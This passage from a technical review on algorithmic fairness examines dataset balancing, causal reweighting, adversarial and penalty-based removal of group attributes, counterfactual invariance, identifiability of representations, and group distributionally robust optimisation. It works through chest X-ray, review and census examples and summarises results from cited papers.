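R is now a separate factor, so it cancels out of the probability of disease given the image, which depends only on X_T. The sign in the X-ray example meets the second condition because it is equally reliable in men and women.

Among models that use only X_T, the balanced predictor has the lowest error in every one of these populations. The proof's stronger conclusion, that no model of any kind has a lower error in any of them, cannot be right if models may use the whole image. The original X-ray table is one of these populations, and there the sex rule scores 95% against 85% for the sign. A clinic that expects the correlation to persist would therefore lose accuracy by balancing. The balanced predictor does have the lowest worst-case error of all models, because its error is the same in every population and no model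 has a lower error on the balanced data.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they apply to an ideal predictor. Schrouff and colleagues add that a real network's internal representation must also allow its final layers to make predictions that do not depend on the attribute. Balancing alone cannot ensure this.

### Four causal graphs

The conditions hold when the task is anti-causal and the correlation is purely spurious. In the X-ray graph, the disease produces the signs in X_T and sex produces the features in X_A. Any path from X_T to sex runs through the disease, so conditioning on the disease blocks it. Likewise, any path from X_A to the disease runs through sex, so conditioning on sex blocks it.

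The conditions usually fail in a causal task. For example, readers rate product reviews for helpfulness, and men might mostly post on a site where readers rate generously. The causal graph would then be text → rating ← site → sex. Text and site both affect the rating, so holding the rating fixed creates an association between the text and the reviewer's sex.

Some invented numbers show the consequence. Half of the reviews by each sex are clear and half are unclear.

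| Share rated helpful | Before balancing, men / women | After balancing, men / women |
|---|---|---|
| Clear reviews | 90% / 60% | 83% / 74% |
| Unclear reviews | 40% / 10% | 26% / 17% |
| All reviews | 65% / 35% | 50% / 50% |

Joint balancing gives extra weight to men's unhelpful reviews, which are mostly unclear, and to women's helpful reviews, which are mostly clear. In the balanced data, 42% of men's reviews are clear, compared with 58% of women's, although men and women wrote equally well. Sex also still helps predict helpfulness after accounting for the text, so training can still lead the model to use it.

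This is an instance of a more general result by Schrouff and colleagues. Joint balancing removes the correlation between answer and attribute, but the balanced data may still differ from data generated without the unwanted causal path. Balancing can also create new associations elsewhere in the data, which is why adding an independence penalty to balanced data can do harm.

Balancing can also fail in anti-causal tasks, for example when there is a second shortcut, such as a scanner type that correlates with both sex and disease. Balancing on sex does not remove the association between scanner type and disease, so marks left by the scanner still help to predict the disease among patients of the same sex.

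Entangled features are the other cause. Suppose breast tissue and fluid cast the same shadow, so that every woman and every diseased man has one. In the balanced table, 750 of the 1,000 patients have the shadow, and 500 of those are ill. A model that used only the shadow would classify all 750 as ill and so misclassify every healthy woman.

If the model can also see the 85% sign, its best rule is to diagnose disease when both the shadow and the sign are present. This rule is correct for 85% of patients in three cells and for all healthy men, who have no shadow. It is more accurate than the sign alone and harms no group, but it is not risk-invariant, because its error depends on how many of the healthy patients are men. Failing risk-invariance is therefore not always a reason to reject a model.

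### Tests of balancing alone

Schrouff and colleagues built a dataset for each of these four graphs. The basic task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. They replaced the top of each image with coloured noise, which was red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. For the causal task, a language model predicted whether readers had found an Amazon review helpful. The shortcut was a meaningless suffix, "xxxx" or "yyyy", added to common words such as "the". In the neutral test data, the shortcut was not correlated with the answer.

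| Task and training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy on neutral data | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, unbalanced | 94% | 72% | 38% | 0.54 |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% | 0.02 |
| Reviews, class-balanced | 66% | 56% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 57% | 58% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Digits with a second shortcut, jointly balanced | 77% | 65% | 56% | 0.09 |
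| Digits with entangled colour, jointly balanced | 90% | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |

For the plain digits, balancing worked as the theory predicts. The model became equally accurate on both kinds of test data, and its worst-group accuracy more than doubled. A classifier trained to predict the colour from the network's internal representation was right 99.6% of the time before balancing and 48.6% afterwards, which is no better than guessing.

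For the reviews, joint balancing also made accuracy nearly the same on both kinds of data and greatly reduced the equalized-odds gap. Schrouff and colleagues describe the fall from 66% to 57% as a large loss. But the suffix accounts for part of the 66%, and the jointly balanced model was slightly better on neutral data, so this comparison alone does not show that balancing destroyed useful information about the text. Stronger evidence of such a loss comes from models with an independence penalty, which were more accurate overall when trained on the original data than on the balanced data.

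The second shortcut for digits was a green cross on the left or right of the image. Balancing on the colour weakened the correlation between cross and colour from −0.60 to −0.16, but the cross still helped to predict the digit. Accuracy fell by 12 points on neutral data, where the cross no longer helped. But even on data like its training data, the model was 10 points less accurate than the model trained without crosses. An extra clue should not make the best possible predictor worse, so imperfect training may explain some of the shortfall.

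The most extreme result, the zero for entangled colour, came from a test that changed more than the correlation. In training, one colour appeared only when both the answer and the attribute were 0. In the test data, the colour depended on the attribute alone, so it also appeared on high digits, a combination absent from the training data. In the X-ray example, the equivalent change would be for diseased men to lose their shadow. The rule that requires both shadow and sign would then classify every diseased man as healthy, and its overall accuracy would be 67.5%, almost the same as the 67.2% that Schrouff and colleagues measured. The experiment shows that balancing does not stop a model from relying on entangled features, but the zero itself arose because the test changed what determined the colour.

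### Balancing too little or too much

These experiments balance one named attribute. Language data contains many more possible shortcuts. In a position paper, *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that balancing cannot remove them all without also removing what the model should learn. They rely mainly on small constructed examples.

The first example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the answer. A model can still classify every phrase correctly by memorising pairs of words. It will then label "not very good" as positive, because "very good" was positive in training, and it will have no basis for labelling "good" on its own.

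One could also balance pairs of words, so that each pair occurs equally often with each label. But in this example only the pairs carry signal, so balancing them would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that the same holds for any collection of texts if every combination of words up to the length of the longest document is balanced. They leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough signal.

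Schrouff and colleagues' conditions help show where this argument applies. Balancing too little corresponds to the graph with a second shortcut, and the green cross experiment confirms that this is a real problem. Balancing too much means breaking the link between the answer and X_T, which joint balancing on a group attribute does not require. In the X-ray table, the sign is as accurate after balancing as before, and it would become useless only if someone also balanced it against the disease.

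The argument about too much balancing applies to methods that treat every predictive feature as suspect. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate features that are irrelevant to the answer, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as "not". Even an ideal reader has to use "not", but a model should ignore the punctuation, so balancing punctuation is safe in principle.

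Balancing the data requires someone to identify every shortcut and record it for each training example. The number of cells, meaning combinations of attributes and answer, doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. With ten such attributes and a yes-or-no answer, there are 2,048 cells, more than the number of patients in the X-ray table. Many cells would be empty, and reweighting the existing examples cannot fill them.

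Schwartz and Stanovsky also question whether complete balancing is desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a model that has learned this can make a sensible guess when a text does not say how someone felt. Complete balancing would remove that default. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as associations between professions and gender, where they think there is good reason to stop a model from relying on the usual pattern. Their objection to the aim of balancing therefore does not apply to most fairness problems, but their doubts about whether balancing works still do.

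### When the difference between groups is real

The exception for social bias is less clear in medicine, where a difference between groups may be a fact that a model needs. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) measured whom joint balancing harms in that case. They repeatedly simulated 10,000 people with accurate diagnoses and trained models with and without the balancing weights. In one setting, a minority group making up 20% of the population had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else.

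The weights raised the model's miss rate among ill people in the minority from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members of the minority. The difference in miss rates between the groups shrank, but about three quarters of the reduction came from worse results for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an audit of average performance would not have revealed the harm.

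The minority bears more of the cost because of how the weights act. For a logistic regression that includes group membership, they shift the predicted log-odds of disease for group a by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = a), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

This moves each group's predictions towards the overall disease rate, which is closest to the largest group's rate. The shift was −0.26 when the group with more disease was the minority, and −0.07 when it was the majority.

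These results depend on the recorded diagnoses being correct. If doctors screen a minority less often and so miss many of its cases, the data will understate that group's rate. The same weights would then raise the group's predicted risk and could correct some of the error. Ionescu and colleagues cite postpartum depression as a case where researchers disagree about whether the true rates differ.

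### Weights from a causal graph

The joint-balancing formula uses only counts, but weights can also be based on causal relationships. In *Causal Fairness-Guided Dataset Reweighting using Neural Networks*, Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) start from a causal graph and weight each person individually to reduce the effect of the attribute on the outcome.

The method trains two linked neural networks. The first reproduces the causal graph, with a small sub-network that computes each variable from its causes. The second uses the same sub-networks but removes the arrows into sex and sets its value by hand, which gives two predicted outcomes for each person, one as a man and one as a woman. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell these two sets of outcomes apart.

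Let d_k be the difference between the discriminator's scores for person k's two predicted outcomes. The method gives each person a weight w_k, chosen to minimise Σ w_k d_k while keeping the average weight at 1 and Σ (w_k − 1)² below a set limit. People whose outcome would depend less on their sex therefore get larger weights. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the networks, and any ordinary classifier can then use the weighted data.

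Zhao and colleagues tested this on US census records, with whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year as the outcome. The total effect of sex on the outcome, along all causal paths, fell from 0.185 to 0.002. The accuracy of a support vector machine, a standard classifier, fell only from 81.8% to 81.1%. The method can also target chosen paths, so it can implement path-specific fairness.

Older people from Europe and Asia tended to receive the highest weights, and younger Black people from Caribbean countries lower ones. The model thus learns less from a group that may already be poorly represented, and correcting for sex could make its predictions worse for some racial groups.

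Causal weights and joint balancing also solve different problems. In the X-ray example, sex does not cause the disease, so its total effect on the disease is zero. A method that removes total effects would have nothing to correct and would leave the shortcut in place. If sex affected the disease through biology, the total effect could be large, and the method would remove it unless the clinic had declared that path fair. Either choice makes sense only if the causal graph is correct, which Zhao and colleagues assume.

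## Conditions under which removing group information helps

Instead of balancing its X-rays, a clinic can train the network to discard information that reveals a patient's sex. This can fail if the network also loses signs of disease, or if it keeps most of the information about sex while appearing to have lost it.

### Adversaries, split representations and penalties

Adversarial removal, which Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied to both fairness and privacy, trains two networks against each other. One turns the image into an internal representation, R. The other, the adversary, tries to predict the group attribute from R. In a typical classifier, the first network minimises

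L_task − λ · L_adv,

where L_task is the error in predicting the answer, L_adv is the adversary's error and λ sets the balance between them. The adversary adjusts its own weights to make L_adv small, while the first network changes R to make it large. Training alternates between the two, ideally until the adversary can only guess.

A split representation, such as Müller and Berens's z₁ and z₂, keeps the attribute but confines it to one part. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) describes a similar design for models that combine images and text.

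An independence penalty adds a direct measure of the dependence between a model's outputs and group membership to the loss, without using a second network. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the distributions of the outputs in two groups and is zero only if they are identical.

Each method can target either of two kinds of independence. Marginal independence, R ⊥ A, means that R has the same distribution among men as among women. Class-conditional independence, R ⊥ A | Y, means that R has the same distribution among diseased men as among diseased women, and the same distribution among healthy men as among healthy women. Predictions computed from R inherit its independence. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that the marginal target therefore implies demographic parity and the class-conditional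 target implies equalized odds.

In the X-ray table, marginal and class-conditional independence lead to very different models. The sign rule ignores sex, but 81.5% of the men have the sign and only 18.5% of the women do. An adversary given only the sign would predict a patient's sex correctly 81.5% of the time, so a network trained for marginal independence has to degrade the sign. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign is equally common in men and women, so a class-conditional adversary would gain no information about sex from it.

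Parikh and colleagues use a known bound to show how much the marginal target can cost. Any predictor that satisfies demographic parity obeys

e_men + e_women ≥ |π_men − π_women|,

where e is the error rate in a group and π is the share of the group that is ill. In the table the right side is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so no such predictor can be more than 55% accurate.

One rule that comes close gives a positive answer to 61% of the men with the sign, all the women with the sign and 39% of the women without it, so half of the men and half of the women get a positive answer. The rule is 54% accurate on the data in the table, and it misses 48% of diseased men but only 9% of diseased women. Even on balanced data, it is right for only 71% of patients, compared with 85% for the sign rule. Because it treats men and women with the same sign differently, the model has to infer each patient's sex from the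 image, even though the aim was to remove sex from the output.

Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern when predicting from Dutch census records whether someone has a high-level occupation. They deleted half of the positive examples among women, which left 20% of women and 62% of men positive. They then transformed the two groups' representations until their distributions matched. The results below include the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

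| Training | AUC for the task | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Marginal independence | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Class-conditional independence | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The evidence for the class-conditional target is less consistent on US income records. One of the paper's tables lists an equalized-odds gap of 0.08 for this target, but the individual runs average 0.43, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training. Partial removal can do better than the theory of complete removal suggests. On chest X-rays with oedema (fluid in the lungs) as the disease, marginal removal at half strength cut the equalized-odds gap from 0.10 to 0.02, compared with 0.05 near full strength.

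Unlike marginal independence, class-conditional independence still holds when the disease becomes more or less common in either group, as long as the disease still looks the same in patients of a given sex. But if ill women in the data are sicker on average than ill men, a network trained for class-conditional independence has to give a severely ill woman and a moderately ill man the same representation.

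### Causal direction and the choice of penalty

The class-conditional target suits the X-ray example, but not every case. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) showed that the right choice of target depends on whether the answer causes the input or the input causes the answer.

Veitch and colleagues start by requiring that f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′ of an attribute A, where f is the predictor and X(a) is the input as it would have been if A had the value a. They call this counterfactual invariance. When A is a characteristic such as sex, it is the same as counterfactual fairness. Because nobody observes both inputs for one person, they look for a consequence of the requirement that they can check in ordinary data.

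A predictor of this kind can use only the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. The causal graph determines how that part relates to the attribute.

| Task | Source of the correlation | Path | What the predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal (X-rays) | Common cause or selection | signs ← disease ← source → sex | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |
| Causal (reviews) | Common cause | text → rating ← site → sex | f(X) ⊥ A |
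| Causal (reviews) | Selection | text → rating → inclusion ← sex | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |

The first two rows follow from the same graphs as the conditions for balancing. Fixing the disease makes its signs independent of sex, but fixing the rating links the text to the reviewer's sex, so a class-conditional penalty would penalize a model that uses only the text. The last row describes a dataset that includes a review only if its rating and the reviewer's sex meet some condition. This selection creates a correlation between text and sex, and fixing the rating removes it. The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the unaffected part of the text would be enough to predict the rating without the association.

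To apply the rule, Veitch and colleagues add one of two penalties to the training loss:

- marginal: MMD between f(X) for A = 0 and f(X) for A = 1;
- class-conditional: the same comparison made separately for Y = 0 and Y = 1, and then added up.

They tested both penalties on Amazon clothing reviews with BERT, a standard language model. In an anti-causal task, they predicted a review's score from its text. They first added a meaningless suffix to common words so that the suffix correlated with the score, as Schrouff and colleagues later did. When they then switched the suffix, the predicted score changed for as few as 1.4% of reviews with the class-conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal one. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy.

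In two further tasks, the unwanted attribute was whether a review was positive or negative. The causal task was to predict how helpful readers found a review, and the anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had a "Clothing" tag. Veitch and colleagues tested how stable the predictions were when they swapped positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. The penalty that matched the causal direction made predictions more stable in both tasks, but in the anti-causal task the marginal penalty made them less stable than using no penalty.

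The matching penalty also held up best when the correlation changed. The sentiment and the answer agreed in 30% of training examples. When tested on data where they agreed in 80%, an ordinarily trained model did worse than chance on the causal task. Another anti-causal task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, which models often judge by words like "not". The class-conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy on this task, while the marginal penalty had no effect. When the class-conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same answer, and worst-group accuracy was zero.

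Counterfactual invariance is not always the most robust choice, because it excludes every feature that the attribute affects, even one that improves predictions in every population. Applying the rule also requires a known causal graph, and Veitch and colleagues do not try to infer the causal direction from the data. The direction is clear for X-rays but less so when a label such as "suitable for the job" is partly a cause of the CV and partly a judgement made after reading it.

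### Three mechanisms of dataset bias

Even with the causal direction settled, datasets can be biased in different ways. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of bias. Let D be the disease, which nobody observes directly, and Y the recorded diagnosis. Let X_D be the image features that the disease causes, and X_A those that the group attribute causes.

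| Mechanism | What differs between groups | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation disparity | How the disease looks, P(X_D given D, A) | Doctors diagnose one group later, so its disease looks more severe |
| Prevalence disparity | How common the disease is, P(D given A) | The dataset contains a larger share of ill men than of ill women |
| Annotation disparity | How people record the disease, P(Y given D, A) | Hospitals that serve different groups apply different diagnostic standards |

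The X-ray table has a prevalence disparity. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives a newer example of an annotation disparity, a language model that makes more errors in some languages than in others when it extracts diagnoses from radiology reports. Any of these disparities can reflect a legitimate difference between groups, but Jones and colleagues assume throughout that they are spurious.

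Under this definition, a dataset is unbiased if Y ⊥ X_A | X_D, meaning that once a model has the signs of disease (X_D), the signs of sex (X_A) add no information about the recorded diagnosis (Y). All three mechanisms can violate this condition.

### Why removal cannot be both effective and harmless

Fair representation learning is meant to remove the group attribute from the data's representation while keeping all other relevant information. Jones and colleagues formalize this aim in two definitions based on mutual information, I(U; V), which measures how much information one variable provides about another.

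- Removal is effective if, in the training data, I(A; R_ord) > I(A; R_fair) = 0. Here R_ord is the representation that ordinary training would learn and R_fair is the one with the attribute removed. There was something to remove, and it is gone.
- Removal is harmless if, in the test data, I(Y; R_fair) = I(Y; X). The new representation says as much about the answer as the whole image does.

They prove that the two cannot both hold if the training and test data come from the same distribution. Their four-step proof assumes that ordinary training encodes the features needed to predict Y and no others.

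1. X_A reveals the attribute, so a representation that is independent of the attribute can depend only on X_D.
2. If the training data are unbiased, ordinary training needs only X_D, and its representation is already independent of the attribute. Removal can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.
3. The information in the image splits into I(Y; X) = I(Y; X_D) + I(Y; X_A | X_D). By step 1, R_fair can hold no more than the first term. Removal can therefore be harmless only if the second term is zero, which means that the test data are unbiased.
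4. If the two datasets share a distribution, that distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased.

The first two steps are not true in general. If the X-ray sign were perfectly reliable, sex would add nothing to it, so the table would count as unbiased, yet a model that encoded only the sign could still guess sex correctly 95% of the time. Parikh and colleagues make this point about features that are entirely specific to the task, which reveal the group whenever the disease is more common in it. Step 1 also does not account for combinations of features. Suppose half of men and half of women have a sign, and let R be 1 for men with the sign and women without it. R is independent of sex, but computing it requires knowing the patient's sex.

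The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument avoids both steps. Suppose removal is harmless and the distributions are the same. Then R_fair retains everything in the image that is relevant to the answer, so one can compute the probability of disease, P(Y = 1 | X), from R_fair alone. Anything computed from R_fair is independent of sex, including this probability. An ideal ordinary model that encoded only this probability would therefore contain no information about sex to remove.

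Researchers usually test fairness methods by splitting one dataset at random, so the training and test data have the same distribution. According to the theorem, removing group information can at best match an ideal ordinary model in such a test. Jones and colleagues think this explains why four earlier benchmarks they cite found no consistent improvement. The theorem is not a reason to avoid removal if someone wants demographic parity for its own sake and accepts a loss of accuracy to get it.

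### What ordinary training really encodes

Both versions of the proof describe an ideal ordinary model, which ignores any feature that does not help. Jones and colleagues concede that a real model may not do this, for instance if it has too little data. Removing group information could then improve accuracy, even on data from the same distribution as the training data, by steering the network away from features that only add noise. They doubt that this matters for large models trained until performance stops improving.

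Group information in the features probably matters even when a classifier does not need it. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model that fitted its training data perfectly but still relied on a shortcut it did not need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove a similar result for classifiers that maximise the margin. Even when the right features separate the classes perfectly, such a classifier also uses the unwanted features if they predict the correct label for the examples closest to the boundary.

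Chest X-ray models strongly violate the assumption. Parikh and colleagues trained ordinary models to detect oedema and an enlarged heart, then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict sex from the models' internal representations. The probes reached an AUC of 0.98 even among patients with the same diagnosis. Predicting sex from the models' final risk scores gave an AUC of only about 0.6. The models encoded far more information about sex than their risk scores contained, so a probe's accuracy does not measure how much a model relies on an attribute.

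The theorem therefore cannot settle whether removal helps a real network. That takes experiments.

### The 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues used five medical image datasets: two of chest X-rays (CheXpert and MIMIC), two of skin images (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of retinal photographs (PAPILA). They split the datasets by sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. In each combination, they put Group 1 (women, for example, or people aged 60 or over) at a disadvantage and left Group 0 unchanged.

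The researchers treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set, each affecting half the ill people in Group 1. They reduced the sharpness of these people's images to create a presentation disparity, deleted their data to create a prevalence disparity, and relabelled them as healthy to create an annotation disparity. They then trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, using ordinary training, marginal adversarial removal and class-conditional adversarial removal. Eleven combinations, each with four versions of the data, three methods and five random seeds, gave 660 runs.

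Marginal removal never helped when both training and test data were unaltered. In all eleven combinations, accuracy fell or barely changed for both groups. Perfect removal would not have lowered accuracy if the original data had been unbiased, so the losses mean that the data contained group differences or that the adversary also removed signs of disease.

When training data were biased and test data were not, removing group information raised Group 1's accuracy by a few points at most, and only with presentation disparities in images that revealed the attribute clearly. It gave little benefit with the other two mechanisms. The way the researchers created the presentation disparity may partly explain this. In the training data, they blurred only images of ill members of Group 1, so the blur revealed both the group and the diagnosis. An adversary that suppressed the blur as a sign of the group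 would also have suppressed it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. A real presentation disparity, such as a later stage of disease, is harder to separate from the disease itself. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) suggests that hidden presentation disparities are one reason why methods for reducing bias have failed on medical images.

The other factor was subgroup separability, which is how easily the group attribute can be predicted from the input. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) introduced the idea. Jones and Glocker report AUCs for classifiers trained to predict each attribute, ranging from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in MIMIC chest X-rays.

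Separability matters to ordinary training because a prediction is a mixture of the predictions for each group:

p(y | x) = Σ_a p(y | x, a) · p(a | x).

If the image x makes the group obvious, p(a | x) is close to 1 for one group, and the model can learn a separate rule for that group, including any bias in its labels. If the image reveals little about the group, the model has to use the same rule for both. Jones and Glocker describe an experiment in which a quarter of the ill people in Group 1 had the wrong label. Accuracy on correctly labelled test data did not fall significantly in any combination where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, Group 1 tended to lose more accuracy as the AUC rose.

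Removal should therefore help most where separability is high, and the experiments support this. When separability was low, removal seriously harmed both groups, with losses of more than ten percentage points in some settings. Jones and colleagues averaged the results over the three mechanisms and compared the eleven combinations using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in which the more separable combination had the better result minus the share in which it had the worse one. τ was 0.60 for Group 0 and 0.56 for Group 1, meaning that the more separable combination did better in 44 and 43 of the 55 pairs, respectively. With class-conditional removal, τ was 0.67 and 0.60. Jones and colleagues suggest that when an image contains few clear signs of the attribute, the remaining clues are hard to separate from signs of disease, so the adversary removes both.

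The trend is clear, but its cause is less clear because the eleven combinations come from only five datasets, and the six with the highest separability are all chest X-rays from two of them. The effect of separability therefore cannot be distinguished from the effects of other properties of chest X-rays or of those two datasets. Each removal method also used one adversary strength for all the datasets, and a strength that suits chest X-rays may be far too high for retinal photographs.

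Removal may also have done little harm to chest X-ray models because it removed little. When Parikh and colleagues used adversarial training on CheXpert, probes could still recover sex with an AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.98 after ordinary training. Even so, the gap in positive predictions between men and women halved for oedema. Parikh and colleagues suspect that many reported benefits of removal come from such partial failure, in which a mild penalty discourages the network from using sex without deleting the signs of disease that correlate with it.

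### Why independence does not identify the right feature

An adversary may do no better than chance at predicting the group attribute because it is weak, not because the attribute has been removed. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran 225,000 model fits and used automated machine learning to test whether the attribute could still be predicted from supposedly fair representations. They concluded that most deterministic methods have serious trouble removing it, although the representations can look fair at first. Parikh and colleagues likewise found cases on chest X-rays where linear probes did no better than chance at predicting a patient's sex, but more flexible probes recovered it.

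Perfect independence would not be enough either. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a network must predict people's profession without using their gender. Its representation has one number for profession and one for gender, which an extra layer must combine into a single number. Two combinations predict profession perfectly and leave the adversary at 50% accuracy. One uses only profession, while the other also uses some gender but separates the professions by a wider margin, so training favors the second.

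Removing the attribute from a trained model can do more damage. A common technique trains a probe for gender and deletes the direction that the probe uses from the model's representation. If gender and profession are correlated, the probe uses both, and deleting its direction mixes them. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a classifier that had used only profession came to depend on gender after this treatment. Repeating the technique enough times can also erase the features needed for the task.

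Veitch and colleagues' penalties likewise do not guarantee the invariance they are meant to produce. Counterfactual invariance implies certain independences, but *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of independences is enough to guarantee it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this and regard their conditions as the closest substitute that observational data allow.

All these failures arise from a problem of identifiability. A hidden feature is identifiable if the data and the assumptions together determine what it is, apart from trivial changes such as a different scale. Jones and colleagues note that a guarantee for fair representation learning under distribution shift would require X_D to be identifiable, which is hard to prove in general.

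Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, show how bad the problem is without any labels. Suppose two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, generate every image, and that both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

Like z₁ and z₂, the mixed factors ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are independent and follow the same bell curve. Because z₁ and z₂ can be recovered from them, they can generate exactly the same images. If z₁ is the severity of a disease and z₂ is a bodily trait that varies with sex, then ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ each contain equal parts of both. A method that uses only images cannot determine which pair is real, however many images it has. Locatello and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, whether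 or not they follow a bell curve. In every alternative they construct, each new factor depends on all the original ones.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real images might have structure that makes the right answer easier to find. To check, Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets of simple images. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not identify which models had separated the factors well without labels for the true factors.

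### Kinds of supervision that help

Fairness methods have labels, usually for both the answer and the attribute. These labels rule out many wrong representations, including some of those in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. But when the two labeled variables are correlated, as in the example of profession and gender, more than one representation can still pass every test. Other kinds of information can narrow the choice.

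In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analyse three forms of weak supervision: labels for some of the factors, pairs of examples known to match on a factor, and pairs ranked by a factor, such as which of two patients has more fluid. They work out which guarantees each form does and does not provide.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) shows that factors can be separated using pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, without labels for which factors changed or how many. Each pair must differ in something, but not in nearly everything. Two X-rays of one patient, taken before and after treatment for fluid around the lungs, come close to meeting this condition. The fluid changes and the patient's sex does not, which helps to separate the two. But the treatment may also leave a drainage tube in the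 image, and if the tube always appears when the fluid goes, the pairs cannot separate the tube from the fluid.

Data from several environments can also help, such as data from hospitals where some underlying factors behave differently. *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding* (2026) lists other sources of information that researchers have used: additional observed variables, interventions, the order of events in time, several views of the same object, and restrictions on the causal graph. Each requires assumptions that researchers have to justify for their data. According to *Beyond identifiability* (2026), researchers have also made much faster progress in showing when hidden causes are identifiable than in building estimators that provably find them from finite data.

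## Experiments on balancing with standard benchmarks

Most evidence on how balancing works in practice comes from four public datasets. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds and divided CelebA and MultiNLI into groups by answer and attribute. Later researchers added CivilComments. The group sizes below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024).

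| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell whether a celebrity is blond | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Tell whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or neither | Words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow but contain a negation |
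| CivilComments | Tell whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of a gender, race, religion or LGBT identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention none |

Of these benchmarks, only CelebA and CivilComments concern people. In CelebA the attribute belongs to the person in the picture, but getting someone's hair colour wrong does little harm. In CivilComments the attribute is the group a comment mentions, regardless of who wrote it. A model might flag harmless comments because they mention Muslims, for example.

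The shortcuts also differ in strength. The background matches the bird in 95% of Waterbirds images. In CivilComments, 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others.

Worst-group accuracy can depend on very few test examples. CelebA's test set contains 180 blond men, so a method that leads by two percentage points in that group classifies only about four more men correctly.

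### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Sagawa and colleagues' method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss in whichever group has the highest:

min_θ max_g E[loss(θ) | group g],

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The training procedure needs a group label for every training example.

1. Give every group g an equal weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1.
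2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the network's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the example, by a step proportional to q_g.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 shifts weight towards the groups where the network does badly, whereas joint balancing sets the weights in advance from the group sizes.

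With standard settings, the method made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. The networks fitted nearly every training example, so even the worst group had almost no training loss left to reduce. The method needed strong regularisation to keep the networks from fitting their training data too closely. Sagawa and colleagues tried penalising large parameters much more heavily and stopping training early.

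| Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training / group DRO | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Large parameter penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse on the two image datasets. A network that cannot fit every example gets some wrong, and the average loss is lowest when those come from the rare groups.

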